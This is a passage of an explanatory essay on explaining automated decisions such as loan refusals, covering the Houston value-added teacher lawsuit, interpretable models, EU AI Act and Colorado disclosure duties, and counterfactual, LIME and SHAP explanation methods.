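The Houston school district in Texas had to give up a score that could not be explained after its teachers went to court. From 2011 to 2015, the district rated many of its teachers partly with software from SAS. The software compared the growth in their pupils' test scores with the state average, then divided the difference by its margin of statistical uncertainty. A teacher who scored below −2 was rated "well below" standard. This rating made up half of a teacher's appraisal at first and 30% in the last year.

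The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas recounts that the school district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and judged head teachers partly on whether it met that goal. The district also added low scores to its official grounds for not renewing a contract.

SAS kept its formulas and code secret from both the district and the teachers. The district did not check the scores or hire anyone to do so, and conceded that teachers could not reproduce them. The teachers' expert also failed to reproduce them, despite having much more access to the code than any teacher. The district also refused to correct individual errors. It told teachers that a correction would mean paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's results.

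The teachers' union and nine teachers sued. Judge Stephen Smith relied on an older case in which the government had dismissed two air traffic controllers after a drug test. The laboratory's urine samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested, and an appeals court overturned the dismissals. Smith saw the same defect in Houston. The constitutional guarantee of due process entitles public employees with a protected interest in their jobs to learn the case against them in enough detail to show any error in it, and the teachers had no way to show one.

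The district objected that it could not force SAS to reveal its secrets. The judge agreed, and wrote that the remedy was to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact", which meant the district could not use them to dismiss people. This is very close to the view that the deployer should bear the consequences of the secrecy.

The judge rejected the teachers' claims that the scores were irrational, too vague and a breach of equal protection, because the constitution lets governments use imprecise tools. On due process, he only refused to rule for the district without a trial, and the parties settled in October 2017 before one took place. According to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the national teachers' union AFT, the district promised not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they cannot independently test or challenge. It also paid $237,000 in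 legal costs. Loewus (2017), in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores*, reported that the district had ended its contract with SAS in 2016 and had not replaced the company.

The loan applicant could not bring the same claim, because the constitutional guarantee binds public bodies, not private banks. The comparison is also weaker than it first appears because a Houston teacher had no other record showing the correct score, while the applicant still has the payslips, which are similar to the urine sample. The Houston reasoning fits better where the model's output cannot be checked against a document, such as a prediction that a person will fall behind on repayments.

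### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that interpretable models usually don't make much worse decisions than black box models. If they did, a ban on automating decisions that cannot be explained would be hard to defend.

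She first argues that explanations produced afterwards by a separate method are unreliable. If such an explanation matched the model in every case, nobody would need the original model, so it must be wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and the people affected cannot tell whether theirs is wrong. With an interpretable model, such as a short list of rules, the explanation is the model itself.

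Rudin rejects as a myth many engineers' assumption that models people can understand must be less accurate, at least for structured data, which come in columns with a clear meaning such as age, income or number of missed payments. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its formula is secret, and it can draw on more than 100 pieces of information. Using data from Broward County in Florida, researchers including Rudin built a list of three rules that predicts new arrests about as accurately. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences.

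The list is hardly fair to young men, but a defendant can see at once that his sex counts against him, and can object.

Her evidence on credit is closer to the loan case. In 2018 the credit scoring company FICO provided home equity loan data for a competition in which teams were to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team built an interpretable model instead. Rudin and Radin (2019), in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?*, report that the accuracy of the methods varied by less than 1%, within the margin of error. Even a real difference of one percentage point would matter to a large lender, since it would affect 1,000 people in 100,000 applications, but it could not justify leaving all 100,000 without a reliable reason.

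Rudin also argues, more theoretically, that many datasets allow a large number of different models that predict almost equally well, and that at least one of them is probably simple. Finding a simple model can take more skill and computing time than training a black box, and a company that sells predictions has little reason to look for one, because customers could copy a formula that fits on a card.

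She proposes something milder than a general ban: organisations should not use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker alternative would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable methods were. To comply, a bank would need to have tried an interpretable model, such as a scorecard, on the same applicants.

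### Human deciders are opaque too

Defenders of automation reply that nobody can inspect a loan officer's reasoning either. People are often wrong about their own reasons, as the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson showed in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly preferred the pair on the far right. Asked why, they cited the quality of the stockings. Nobody mentioned the position, and almost all denied that it had influenced them. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues therefore argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that it is a double standard to demand more of algorithms than the kind of reasons people give each other.

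Nobody expects a loan officer to explain a decision by describing their brain activity, which is a good argument against requiring a full account of a model's weights. It is a weaker argument against requiring reasons that the bank will stand by. An officer who writes "two part-time jobs do not count as stable" has stated a rule. The applicant can dispute it, a manager can overrule it, and colleagues will notice if the officer approves a similar file the next day. A language model can write the same sentence, but nothing ensures that it will apply the rule to the next file. An officer's prejudice also affects only the files that officer handles, while a model's may affect every applicant at every bank that uses it.

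Lenders have used scorecards for decades. For an ordinary loan, the realistic alternative to a language model is often a scorecard, which is a transparent table of points.

### Documents that do not fit in a table

Rudin's strongest results concern data already in columns. Payslips arrive as scans and photographs in dozens of layouts, which a three-rule list cannot process. This problem is manageable for the loan, because the bank can extract the data in one step and apply a readable rule to make the decision in another, an arrangement that a later section examines. Some decisions can't be divided this way. Whether a worker had good cause to quit may depend on a long letter about a supervisor's behaviour, which a scorecard cannot assess.

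In such cases the view requires a person to decide, which takes longer. If a ban reversed the time savings that Nevada reports for unemployment appeals, claimants would wait longer for money they need for rent. Defenders of the ban have to accept the delay or find the money for more staff. The ban could also hurt some of the people it is meant to protect. An applicant with an unusual work history might fail a crude scorecard but do well with a model that analyzes bank statements in detail.

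How much weight this deserves depends on how well the model reads, because a fast decision is of little use to someone who is wrongly refused. The model in the loan example made a reading error, and Nevada's tool sometimes cited the wrong law in tests.

### Use that nobody records

A ban might also lead decision-makers to use AI models in secret. A loan officer with 40 files and no approved tool can paste the payslips into a public chatbot, copy out the answer and sign the refusal. The applicant would then be worse off than with an official system, because there might be no record of the prompt or the model version. Similarly, the humanities grantees learned of ChatGPT's role only through their lawsuit.

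But DOGE's staff used ChatGPT because it was quick, not because of a ban, and they might have used it whatever the agency's official system was. Milder rules carry the same risk. If a bank has to obtain documents from the vendor or test a model before using it, its staff are just as tempted to skip those steps. The objection is therefore a weak reason to allow models to decide. It is a better reason to require staff to record every use of a model in a case, and to punish them if they conceal it.

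### Deciding and assisting

The Dutch draft and Article 22 of the GDPR cover only models that make the decision themselves, so a bank may still use an opaque model as an aid. A deployer can exploit this by calling every refusal a human decision.

The Houston district similarly argued that the score was only one factor, which a hearing officer could ignore. The judge doubted that any officer would feel free to disregard the number the district used to identify ineffective teachers. He did not hold that every use of a secret score is unlawful, and he mentioned a 2016 Wisconsin ruling that allowed a risk score in sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence. The Houston decision depended on how much room the district's policies left for disagreement with the score.

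A Dutch parliamentary paper in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government's official publications, states that human involvement must be more than symbolic and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) reports that the authority's July 2025 guidance requires assessors to consider all relevant factors beyond those the algorithm used.

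For the loan, a model may therefore find the payslips among the uploaded documents, translate them or list the employers, provided the officer then reads the payslips. If the officer sees only a summary with the words "job ended in March", the model has in effect decided, even though it recommended nothing. A recommendation to decline is riskier still, because the officer starts from that answer and looks for reasons to reject it.

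Extending the ban to all assistance would close this gap, but it would also rule out valuable help, such as the search tool, the translation, and a second model that compares the refusal with the payslips and flags that the two jobs overlap.

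## The view that the vendor must supply the missing information

Banks that use language models to decide on loans, or to help an officer decide, depend on the models' vendors for much of the information they would need to explain a refusal. Supporters of vendor disclosure would let banks keep using the models, provided that the vendors share what they know.

A model provider has usually tested its model far more than any one customer could. Suppose its engineers noticed that the model often mistakes two overlapping jobs for two successive ones when it reads scanned payslips. A sentence in the documentation would let every bank add a check. Otherwise, each bank has to discover the flaw for itself, and wrongly refuses applicants until it does. Drug manufacturers have to list known side effects in the leaflet for much the same reason, since neither doctors nor patients could discover them alone.

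Small banks also can't negotiate with a provider that offers everyone the same terms, so a law may obtain information that no single customer could. A documented warning is useful evidence too, because a bank that had read about the payslip problem and added no check would find it hard to call the refusal an unforeseeable accident.

The weakness of this view is that even the provider, which has access to the weights, may not know why the model wrote "unstable income" about one applicant. Lawmakers have therefore mostly asked for information about how a model behaves in general.

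### Instructions for use under the AI Act

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include those that assess creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems so that deployers can interpret the output, and must supply instructions for use. The instructions must cover the system's purpose and accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may endanger people's rights, and the arrangements for human oversight. Where relevant, they must also cover how well the system works for particular groups, what input it needs, how to read its logs, and which of its features help explain its output.

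If the bank had bought a finished loan tool from a system vendor, it could expect to learn from these instructions how accurate the tool is and when to distrust it. But several of the most useful items are required only "where applicable" or "when appropriate". If a tool has no means of explaining its output, the vendor has none to describe. A strict regulator might reply that deployers can't interpret such a tool's output, so the vendor should not sell it for this purpose.

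No regulator can test that argument yet, because the EU has postponed Article 13 of the Act to December 2027.

### When the bank becomes the provider

The bank in the loan example wrote its own instructions for a general-purpose model instead of buying a finished tool, and this changes who has which duties. Under Article 25, a company that changes the purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, and the article expressly includes general-purpose systems. A bank that builds a tool on a bare model is probably a provider anyway under the Act's general definition, because it develops a system and puts it into service under its own name. Either way, from December 2027 the bank would have to test the tool's accuracy, draw up the technical documentation and write instructions for use that only the bank itself would read.

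The vendor can supply some of the missing information alone, for instance by running old applications through the tool and counting the misread payslips. For the rest it needs the company that trained the model, and Article 25 gives it two claims. First, the original provider of a system must cooperate with the new provider, hand over the necessary information and give whatever technical access the new provider can reasonably expect, subject to trade secrets. Second, the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with anyone who supplies a component or service for it, specifying the information and access the supplier will give.

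The duty to cooperate has a large exception. It does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The provider could say so in its standard terms and keep selling to banks without giving them any documentation.

It is uncertain whether such boilerplate works. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider states in its sales material as well as in its instructions and technical documentation. A provider would have a weak case if its terms ruled out credit scoring while its sales staff demonstrated credit scoring to banks. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. The guidelines are not binding, according to the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026). They also deal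 only with classification and leave the duties of providers and deployers to later guidelines, so even the final version may not settle when a provider can refuse to share information. Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

### What the model provider owes under Article 53

A bank that builds its own tool has another claim, even if a clause prohibits high-risk uses. Since August 2025, Article 53(1)(b) has required providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The documentation must give those companies a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act, but it need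 not reveal trade secrets.

Annex XII sets the minimum content, which includes the tasks the provider intends the model for, the usage policy, the release date, the architecture and number of parameters, the format and maximum length of inputs and outputs, and the type, origin and curation of the training data. Most of this would help a programmer more than an applicant. The list does not mention error rates or the kinds of document that the model reads badly, so the bank would have to argue that the general duty to describe limitations covers them. Only the longer list for the authorities, in Annex XI, covers how the provider looked for biases in its training data.

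The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, combines both lists in a Model Documentation Form. The form shows whether each entry is for the EU's AI Office, national authorities, companies that build on the model, or several of these. Companies that sign the code's transparency chapter also promise to answer a customer's request for further necessary information, normally within 14 days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

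The promise to answer requests may be more useful to the bank than the form. The bank can ask a specific question, such as whether the model has known problems with payslips from two employers at once. If the provider ignores its duties under Article 53, the bank can complain to the AI Office. But the article protects companies that build systems. If the bank had bought a finished loan tool, the vendor would receive the documents and pass on whatever it thinks Article 13 requires.

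### Colorado's act of 2026

Colorado has based a statute on vendor disclosure. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026 to replace the state's AI act of 2024, which never took effect. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that the new act applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it. Davis Polk, another law firm, points out that the legislature dropped the compulsory risk-management programmes, the impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care. The new act consists mostly of duties to give people information.

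The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that "materially influences" a decision about, for example, a loan, an insurance policy, a home, a job or a public benefit. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the result, so a loan officer's signature doesn't exempt a refusal from the act. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) compares the act with California's rules in *A view from DC* and notes that the Colorado act applies to organisations of any size, including nonprofits.

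#### From the developer to the deployer

The act calls the supplier a developer. It must give each deployer, in a form the deployer can reasonably understand:

- a general statement of the intended uses and of known harmful or inappropriate ones
- the categories of data used for training, as far as the developer knows them
- known limitations, including circumstances in which nobody should use the technology
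- instructions for use, monitoring and human review
- any further information the deployer reasonably needs to inform consumers

Developers may protect their trade secrets, but must tell the deployer when they withhold information the deployer needs to inform consumers. They must also notify deployers within a reasonable time of material updates, including changes to model parameters or default settings that are likely to affect the output. Public release notes are enough if the developer alerts each deployer to them. Developers and deployers must keep records for at least three years, and developers' records must include version identifiers and change logs.

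The update notices could be important to someone who appeals. If the provider replaced the model between the refusal and the appeal, rerunning the file might return "approve" without showing whether the first answer was wrong. The notice and the version number would at least let the bank know that it was testing a different model.

These duties apply only if the developer marketed, configured, contracted or otherwise offered the technology for such decisions. A company that supplies a component isn't a developer if someone builds the component into a decision tool without its knowledge. Nor is a company that develops a tool purely for its own use. In the loan example, the model provider could say it sells a general-purpose model and the bank could say it built the loan tool for itself, so nobody might have to write the documents. European law makes the bank the provider in the same situation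 and gives it the whole burden. A provider that advertises what banks do with its product, as Google Cloud did with Lloyds's income checks, would find it harder to claim that it never marketed the product for lending.

Another exemption covers tools used solely to summarise, organise or translate information for human review. The reason "unstable income" is probably an inference about the applicant that affects the result, which would bring the tool back under the act. A summary with the words "job ended in March" would be harder to classify.

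#### From the deployer to the applicant

The deployer must announce beforehand that it uses the technology, which it can do with a prominent public notice. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, it must describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language. It must also tell the applicant how to request the system's name and version, the developer's name, and the types and sources of personal data used.

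The deployer owes these last details only to the extent that the developer has supplied the necessary information. That seems fair to a bank that can't force its supplier to disclose it. But the applicant's letter will then lack whatever the developer didn't supply, and the bank doesn't have to state in the letter whether it ever asked.

The applicant can also have wrong facts corrected, but the act doesn't require the correction of opinions, predictions or scores. For example, payslips can disprove the claim "job ended in March", but a bank could call "unstable income" an opinion.

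#### Human review without the weights

Someone who has been refused can ask for "meaningful human review". The act defines this as a review by someone who can change the decision, is trained for the task, considers the available relevant primary evidence and does not simply default to the system's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of input and the principal factors behind it. Nobody has to disclose source code, weights or other trade secrets for this purpose.

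The primary evidence for the loan is the payslips, which the bank already holds. The term "principal factors" is ambiguous. A vendor can list the factors that such a system generally considers, such as income, employment and debts, but the vendor of a language model may be unable to identify reliably the factors that produced this particular output.

The act grants the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The attorney general's first draft of the implementing rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require weighing the harm, whether it can be reversed, the cost of the review, the deployer's size and several other factors. The deployer would have to prove with specific evidence that a review was unreasonable. For severe and irreversible denials of a basic need, such as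 housing, the draft presumes that a review is reasonable. Denial of a consumer loan might not qualify for that presumption, but reading two sets of payslips takes a few minutes, so a bank would have difficulty showing that the review was too expensive.

#### Fault and enforcement

When a consumer sues for discrimination under Colorado's existing laws, the court must divide fault between developer and deployer according to each one's share in the violation. A developer is liable only for uses that it intended, advertised, contracted for or otherwise provided for. The act also voids contract clauses that would make one company pay for the other's discriminatory acts or omissions, so a large developer can't use its standard terms to pass its share to a deployer such as a bank. A developer can still rely on such a clause if it supplied the required documents and the deployer used the product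 in a way the developer never provided for. This gives developers a financial reason to write the documents.

The disclosure duties themselves have weaker enforcement. Only the attorney general can enforce them, and until 2030 must usually give companies 60 days to correct a violation before taking action. The applicant can't sue over a missing notice. For the 2026–27 budget year, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the act, assuming the work would take less than half of one additional employee's time.

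#### The attorney general's rules

The draft rules of 11 August 2026 would tighten several of these duties. One provision covers companies in the middle of the supply chain, and its example is a firm that builds and sells an application based on another company's language model. The firm would have to obtain the model developer's documentation, as far as possible, and pass it to its customers. The EU's rules do not directly require companies to pass everything on.

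Under the draft, a developer that withholds information would have to name the legal authority for doing so. If the reason is a trade secret, the developer would still have to supply enough information to comply with the act, in a form that doesn't reveal the secret. The draft also says developers should include instructions, as appropriate, for finding the reasoning and primary factors behind a specific output. This is the closest any of these texts comes to a request for information from the vendor about one person's case.

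A deployer would also breach the draft if it could not accurately explain the principal reasons why the technology influenced an adverse decision. The draft makes no exception for deployers whose supplier can't explain them either, which is close to the Dutch draft guidance. But for most loans, it would accept the federal adverse action notice instead, provided the lender adds the details about the system and the applicant's rights.

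The department issued a revised draft on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, that the revised draft still makes deployers name each source of personal data and presumes that they know which sources their vendors used. Crenshaw added that the draft also presumes an output influenced a decision whenever the decision-maker reviewed it and the outcome matched. Tech and banking groups asked for changes and more time at a hearing on 26 October, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*, while EPIC, a privacy organisation, testified for stronger rules. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page lists 1 January 2027 as the deadline for adopting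 the final version.

### Terms that buyers and sellers write themselves

A customer with enough money can demand information without waiting for a law to require it. Nevada's contract with Google, for instance, contains an accuracy target for draft rulings, and the Houston school district might have avoided its lawsuit if it had bought the right to check the teachers' scores. National governments can make such terms standard.

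In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget, which sets rules for federal agencies, issued two memoranda on AI. M-25-21 covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies must test it before use, assess its impact, monitor it and, where appropriate, give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. An agency without access to the model or its data must test the model another way, such as by querying it and examining the answers. M-25-22 covers purchasing and directs agencies to write contracts that let them monitor a system's performance, protect them from dependence on one vendor and stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. Neither memorandum makes access to a model's weights a standard requirement.

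Canada's federal government asks for more in its Directive on Automated Decision-Making. As amended in 2023, the directive requires departments that use proprietary software in such decisions to obtain and keep every released version of it. The government must also keep the right to access and test the system for an audit, an investigation or a court case, and may bring in outside auditors. A department that complied could rerun a disputed decision years later on the same software. This works when the vendor can deliver a copy of the program, but the provider of a hosted language model is unlikely to hand over its weights. A department would then have to negotiate a substitute, such as a promise to keep the old version running.

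Vendors also set terms for their customers. By late 2025, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including credit, insurance and essential government services, without human review. Google's policy required human supervision of automated decisions that could harm people's rights in fields such as finance, housing and social welfare. Anthropic listed loan approvals among its high-risk uses. If the output of such a use went to consumers, the customer had to have a qualified professional check it first and had to disclose that AI was involved.

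If bank staff only passed on the model's "decline", the bank may well have broken its provider's policy. The applicant isn't a party to the contract between the bank and the provider and gets no rights from it, although the breach would be awkward for the bank in court. The policies also weaken the providers' position on disclosure. Credit scoring is on the AI Act's high-risk list whether or not a person reviews the result. A provider that permits it with human review has not clearly excluded high-risk use, so it probably can't rely on the exception in Article 25.

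### How much providers disclose now

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged about 40 points, down from 58 a year earlier, but the researchers had revised the questions, so the two averages aren't exactly comparable. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, scored 14 each.

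Companies as a group were most secretive about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people use the models after release and with what effect. Someone who suspects that a model marks down people with several part-time jobs would want to know about the training data and the effects in use. The index counts public disclosure, and a provider may tell its business customers more in confidence. But IBM's score is some evidence that a company can be transparent and stay in business, even if IBM competes less directly for the customers of the largest chatbots.

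### Secrecy and cost

Crenshaw objects that scores and other outputs often reflect proprietary models, and that disclosing them could help competitors or fraudsters work out a model's logic. Disclosing an output such as "unstable income" for one applicant reveals very little. Thousands of scores, each with the data behind it, would reveal more, and a published warning that a loan tool overlooks altered scans would help forgers. These risks are reasons to send some information to the bank in confidence, but much weaker reasons to withhold it from the bank, which has to guard against forged payslips anyway.

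Crenshaw also says that tracing every source of data through several layers of vendors may be impossible for companies that handle many decisions, and that Colorado has published no estimate of what its rules would cost. The Chamber proposes that deployers name only the categories of sources and the supplier that gave them the data directly. This would make little difference in the loan case, since the data came from the applicant. It would matter more to someone refused because of a false entry at a data broker two companies back, who could not correct the entry without knowing where it was.

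Business groups had fought the 2024 act on similar grounds. *Colorado Act Legislation*, an article by the law firm Taft, describes warnings that technology companies would avoid the state. The new act is much cheaper to obey, because a developer can write most of the documents once and send them to every customer. That fixed cost is still a greater burden for a ten-person firm selling a claims tool than for the provider of the underlying model, and strict rules could leave banks with fewer suppliers.

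Providers of general-purpose models have a better argument, which is that they don't know what their customers will do with the model. Its error rate on clean payslips in English is a poor guide to its error rate on photographed ones in Polish, and a bank can change the result by rewording a sentence in its instructions. A provider that had to document the model for every possible decision would probably produce hundreds of pages of warnings that nobody would read. This is a good reason to make the bank test its own use, but it doesn't excuse the provider from passing on the flaws it has found or announcing a new version.

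### What the documents would tell the refused applicant

Suppose the bank had received everything that Article 13 and the Colorado act require, and had passed on whatever the applicant asked for.

| The applicant's question | Most useful vendor document | Does it answer the question? |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model misread my payslips? | Known limitations | No, but it may show that such errors happen; the payslips prove this one |
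| Did it count against me that I have two employers? | Principal factors, or instructions for finding them | Only in general terms, unless the vendor has a reliable way to trace one output |
| Does the model mark down people with several part-time jobs? | Accuracy for particular groups | Only if the vendor tested that group |
| Should the bank have used this model for loans? | Intended uses and usage policy | Often yes |
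| Has the model changed since my refusal? | Version number and update notices | Yes, if the bank recorded the version |

The documents are most useful for challenging the bank's decision to use the model. If the vendor had warned against using it on scanned financial documents, or had required a human check that never took place, the applicant would have a strong complaint without knowing anything about how the model works. The documents could also help to show a pattern of errors affecting a particular group, but vendors tend to test for groups named in discrimination law, such as women or older people, and seldom for people with two part-time jobs.

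The documents contain very little information about why the bank refused this applicant, because the vendor wrote them before the applicant applied. They describe how the model usually behaves, and a model that reads 98% of payslips correctly may still have misread this applicant's. A bank could even cite the 98% figure as a reason to trust the model's output over the applicant's objection.

The provider may hold one record specific to this case, the full text of the model's reasoning. It might contain a line such as "first employment ends in March, new employment begins", which would point to the mistake. Neither Annex XII nor the Colorado act expressly requires the provider to hand over this text, or to keep it until the applicant has had time to appeal. A bank that wants the text has to ask for it in the contract, before refusing anyone.

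## The view that a decision can be explained without opening the model

A bank whose vendor tells it little about a model can still test the model by changing something in an application, submitting it again and seeing whether the answer changes. Supporters of explaining decisions from outside the model believe that such tests can give a refused applicant most of what they need for an appeal.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, made the best-known case for this view. They argue that people want an explanation so that they can understand the outcome, contest it, or find out what to change before applying again, and that none of this requires knowing the model's internal logic. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to a person who earns £30,000 a year and tells them it would have lent to them at £45,000. That person can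 check whether the bank has their income right, and can judge whether a pay rise would make it worth reapplying.

A counterfactual explanation also helps people find mistakes in their data by narrowing the search to a few entries. An organisation may hold tens of thousands of entries about someone, and the GDPR's right to correct data doesn't require it to say which ones affected the decision. Wachter and colleagues want organisations to give counterfactual explanations on request, after approvals as well as refusals, and even if a person took part in the decision. A bank could also promise the loan to anyone who meets the stated terms within a set period.

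They also held that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation. The court in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* disagreed, but it left room for the counterfactuals they had proposed.

### Three methods on one application

Suppose the bank's tool reduces the file to two entries, the employment record and the debts, and the model decides from those. The bank replaces one or both entries with those of a typical applicant and runs each version many times. In this invented example, the model approves the following shares:

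| Employment record | Debts | Runs that return "approve" |
|---|---|---|
| One job lost, another found (as the tool recorded it) | The applicant's | 10% |
| Continuous | The applicant's | 70% |
| One job lost, another found | Typical | 40% |
| Continuous | Typical | 80% |

#### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual search looks for an altered application, $x'$, that gets the desired answer while staying as close as possible to the real one, $x$. Wachter and colleagues write this as

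$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

Here $f(x')$ is the model's result for the altered application, $y'$ is the desired result and $d$ is the distance between the original and altered applications. The search finds the best $x'$ for a small $\lambda$, then raises $\lambda$, which gives more weight to reaching the desired result, and repeats until $f(x')$ is close enough to $y'$.

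To measure distance, they add up the changes in all the entries, after dividing each by how much that entry typically varies between people:

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

MAD stands for median absolute deviation, the median gap between people's values and the middle value. If the MAD for monthly income is 600 euros, a rise of 300 euros counts as 0.5. If the MAD for debts is 2,000 euros, paying off 4,000 euros counts as 2. The formula tends to favour changing one or two entries over changing all of them slightly, which makes the result easier to explain.

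In the table, replacing the employment record alone raises approval from 10% to 70%, while replacing the debts alone raises it only to 40%. If the bank approves applications above 50%, the counterfactual to give the applicant is a continuous employment record.

The search's results depend heavily on the choice of distance. Wachter and colleagues tried the search on a small neural network that predicts law students' grades from their earlier grades, an entrance exam and their race. With a cruder distance, it returned earlier grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4, which no student could have. With the formula above, it found that the network would have predicted an average grade for one student if the student had scored higher on the exam and been white.

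People may also read too much into a counterfactual. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) points out that a loan applicant's intuitive reading can be wrong for a complex model. An applicant who learns that an income of £45,000 would have been enough will assume that £50,000 would have been too, but the model could still reject them at £50,000.

#### LIME

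Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, or LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one case:

1. Divide the case into parts that a person can understand, such as entries or words. Write 1 for a part that stays and 0 for a part that the test removes or replaces.
2. Switch parts off at random to create many altered versions, and record the model's answer to each.
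3. Give versions closer to the original more weight.
4. Find the weighted sum of a few parts that best fits the recorded answers.

In symbols, LIME chooses the simple formula $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g)$$

where $z$ is an altered version, $z'$ is the same version written as ones and zeros, $\pi_x$ is its weight, and $\Omega$ penalises formulas that are too long to understand.

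For the loan, suppose the real application has weight 1, versions with one replaced entry have weight 1/4, and the version with both replaced has weight 1/16. The best-fitting formula for the approval rate is then 93 − 56*E* − 26*D* per cent. *E* is 1 if the employment record is as the tool recorded it, *D* is 1 if the debts are the applicant's own, and each is 0 if that entry is replaced. The formula gives 11% for the real application and 93% for the version with both entries replaced, where the model gave 10% and 80%. LIME's weighting allows this larger error far from the case so that the formula is more accurate close to it.

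LIME can expose bad reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a program that sorted online posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. The program was right 94% of the time, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion.

Wachter and colleagues object that the result depends on how wide an area around the case the formula has to cover. They compare it to asking for directions north, where pointing north is good enough for a short trip, but on a longer one the road may double back. In their demonstration, two formulas fitted around the same point sloped in opposite directions.

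#### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which divides the difference between a typical result and the applicant's result among the factors. It uses Shapley values, which game theorists devised for sharing a group's winnings fairly among its members. The contribution of factor $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

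Here $F$ is the set of all factors, $S$ is any group of factors that excludes $i$, and $f(S)$ is the result when only the factors in $S$ have the applicant's values. The formula averages the effect of adding factor $i$ over all possible orders of adding the factors.

Two factors can be ordered in only two ways, so each order has a weight of one half. Employment lowers approval from 80% to 40% if it comes first, and from 70% to 10% if it comes after debts.

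- Employment: ½ × [(40 − 80) + (10 − 70)] = −50 points
- Debts: ½ × [(70 − 80) + (10 − 40)] = −20 points

Together they account for the whole drop from 80% to 10%. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that add up contributions in this way, only Shapley values match the model's result exactly and meet two other reasonable conditions. They also showed that LIME produces the same values with one particular choice of weights.

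An applicant can use SHAP values to see which entry to check, but not what would have been enough for approval. The values also depend on whom the bank picks as its typical applicant. The number of versions needed doubles with each factor, from four for two factors to more than a million for twenty, so in practice the software only estimates the values from a sample.

### When the input is a file of documents

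In research on language models and credit risk, LIME and SHAP are the most common methods of explaining a model's outputs after it has produced them, according to the review *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk* (2025). They are easiest to apply when the model receives a table of entries, but the loan applicant uploaded payslips and bank statements.

The tester must first decide what counts as a factor, since they could remove single words, lines, pages or whole documents. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that scores large units of text, then divides only the most important ones further. It uses about ten queries per unit, whereas LIME normally uses thousands per case, regardless of the case's length. For a file of 12 documents, that means about 120 queries to find the important document and another 200 to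 test the 20 lines in it. The method needs only the text that the model returns, which suits a hosted model, but the paper tests it on summaries and question answering, not on decisions about people.

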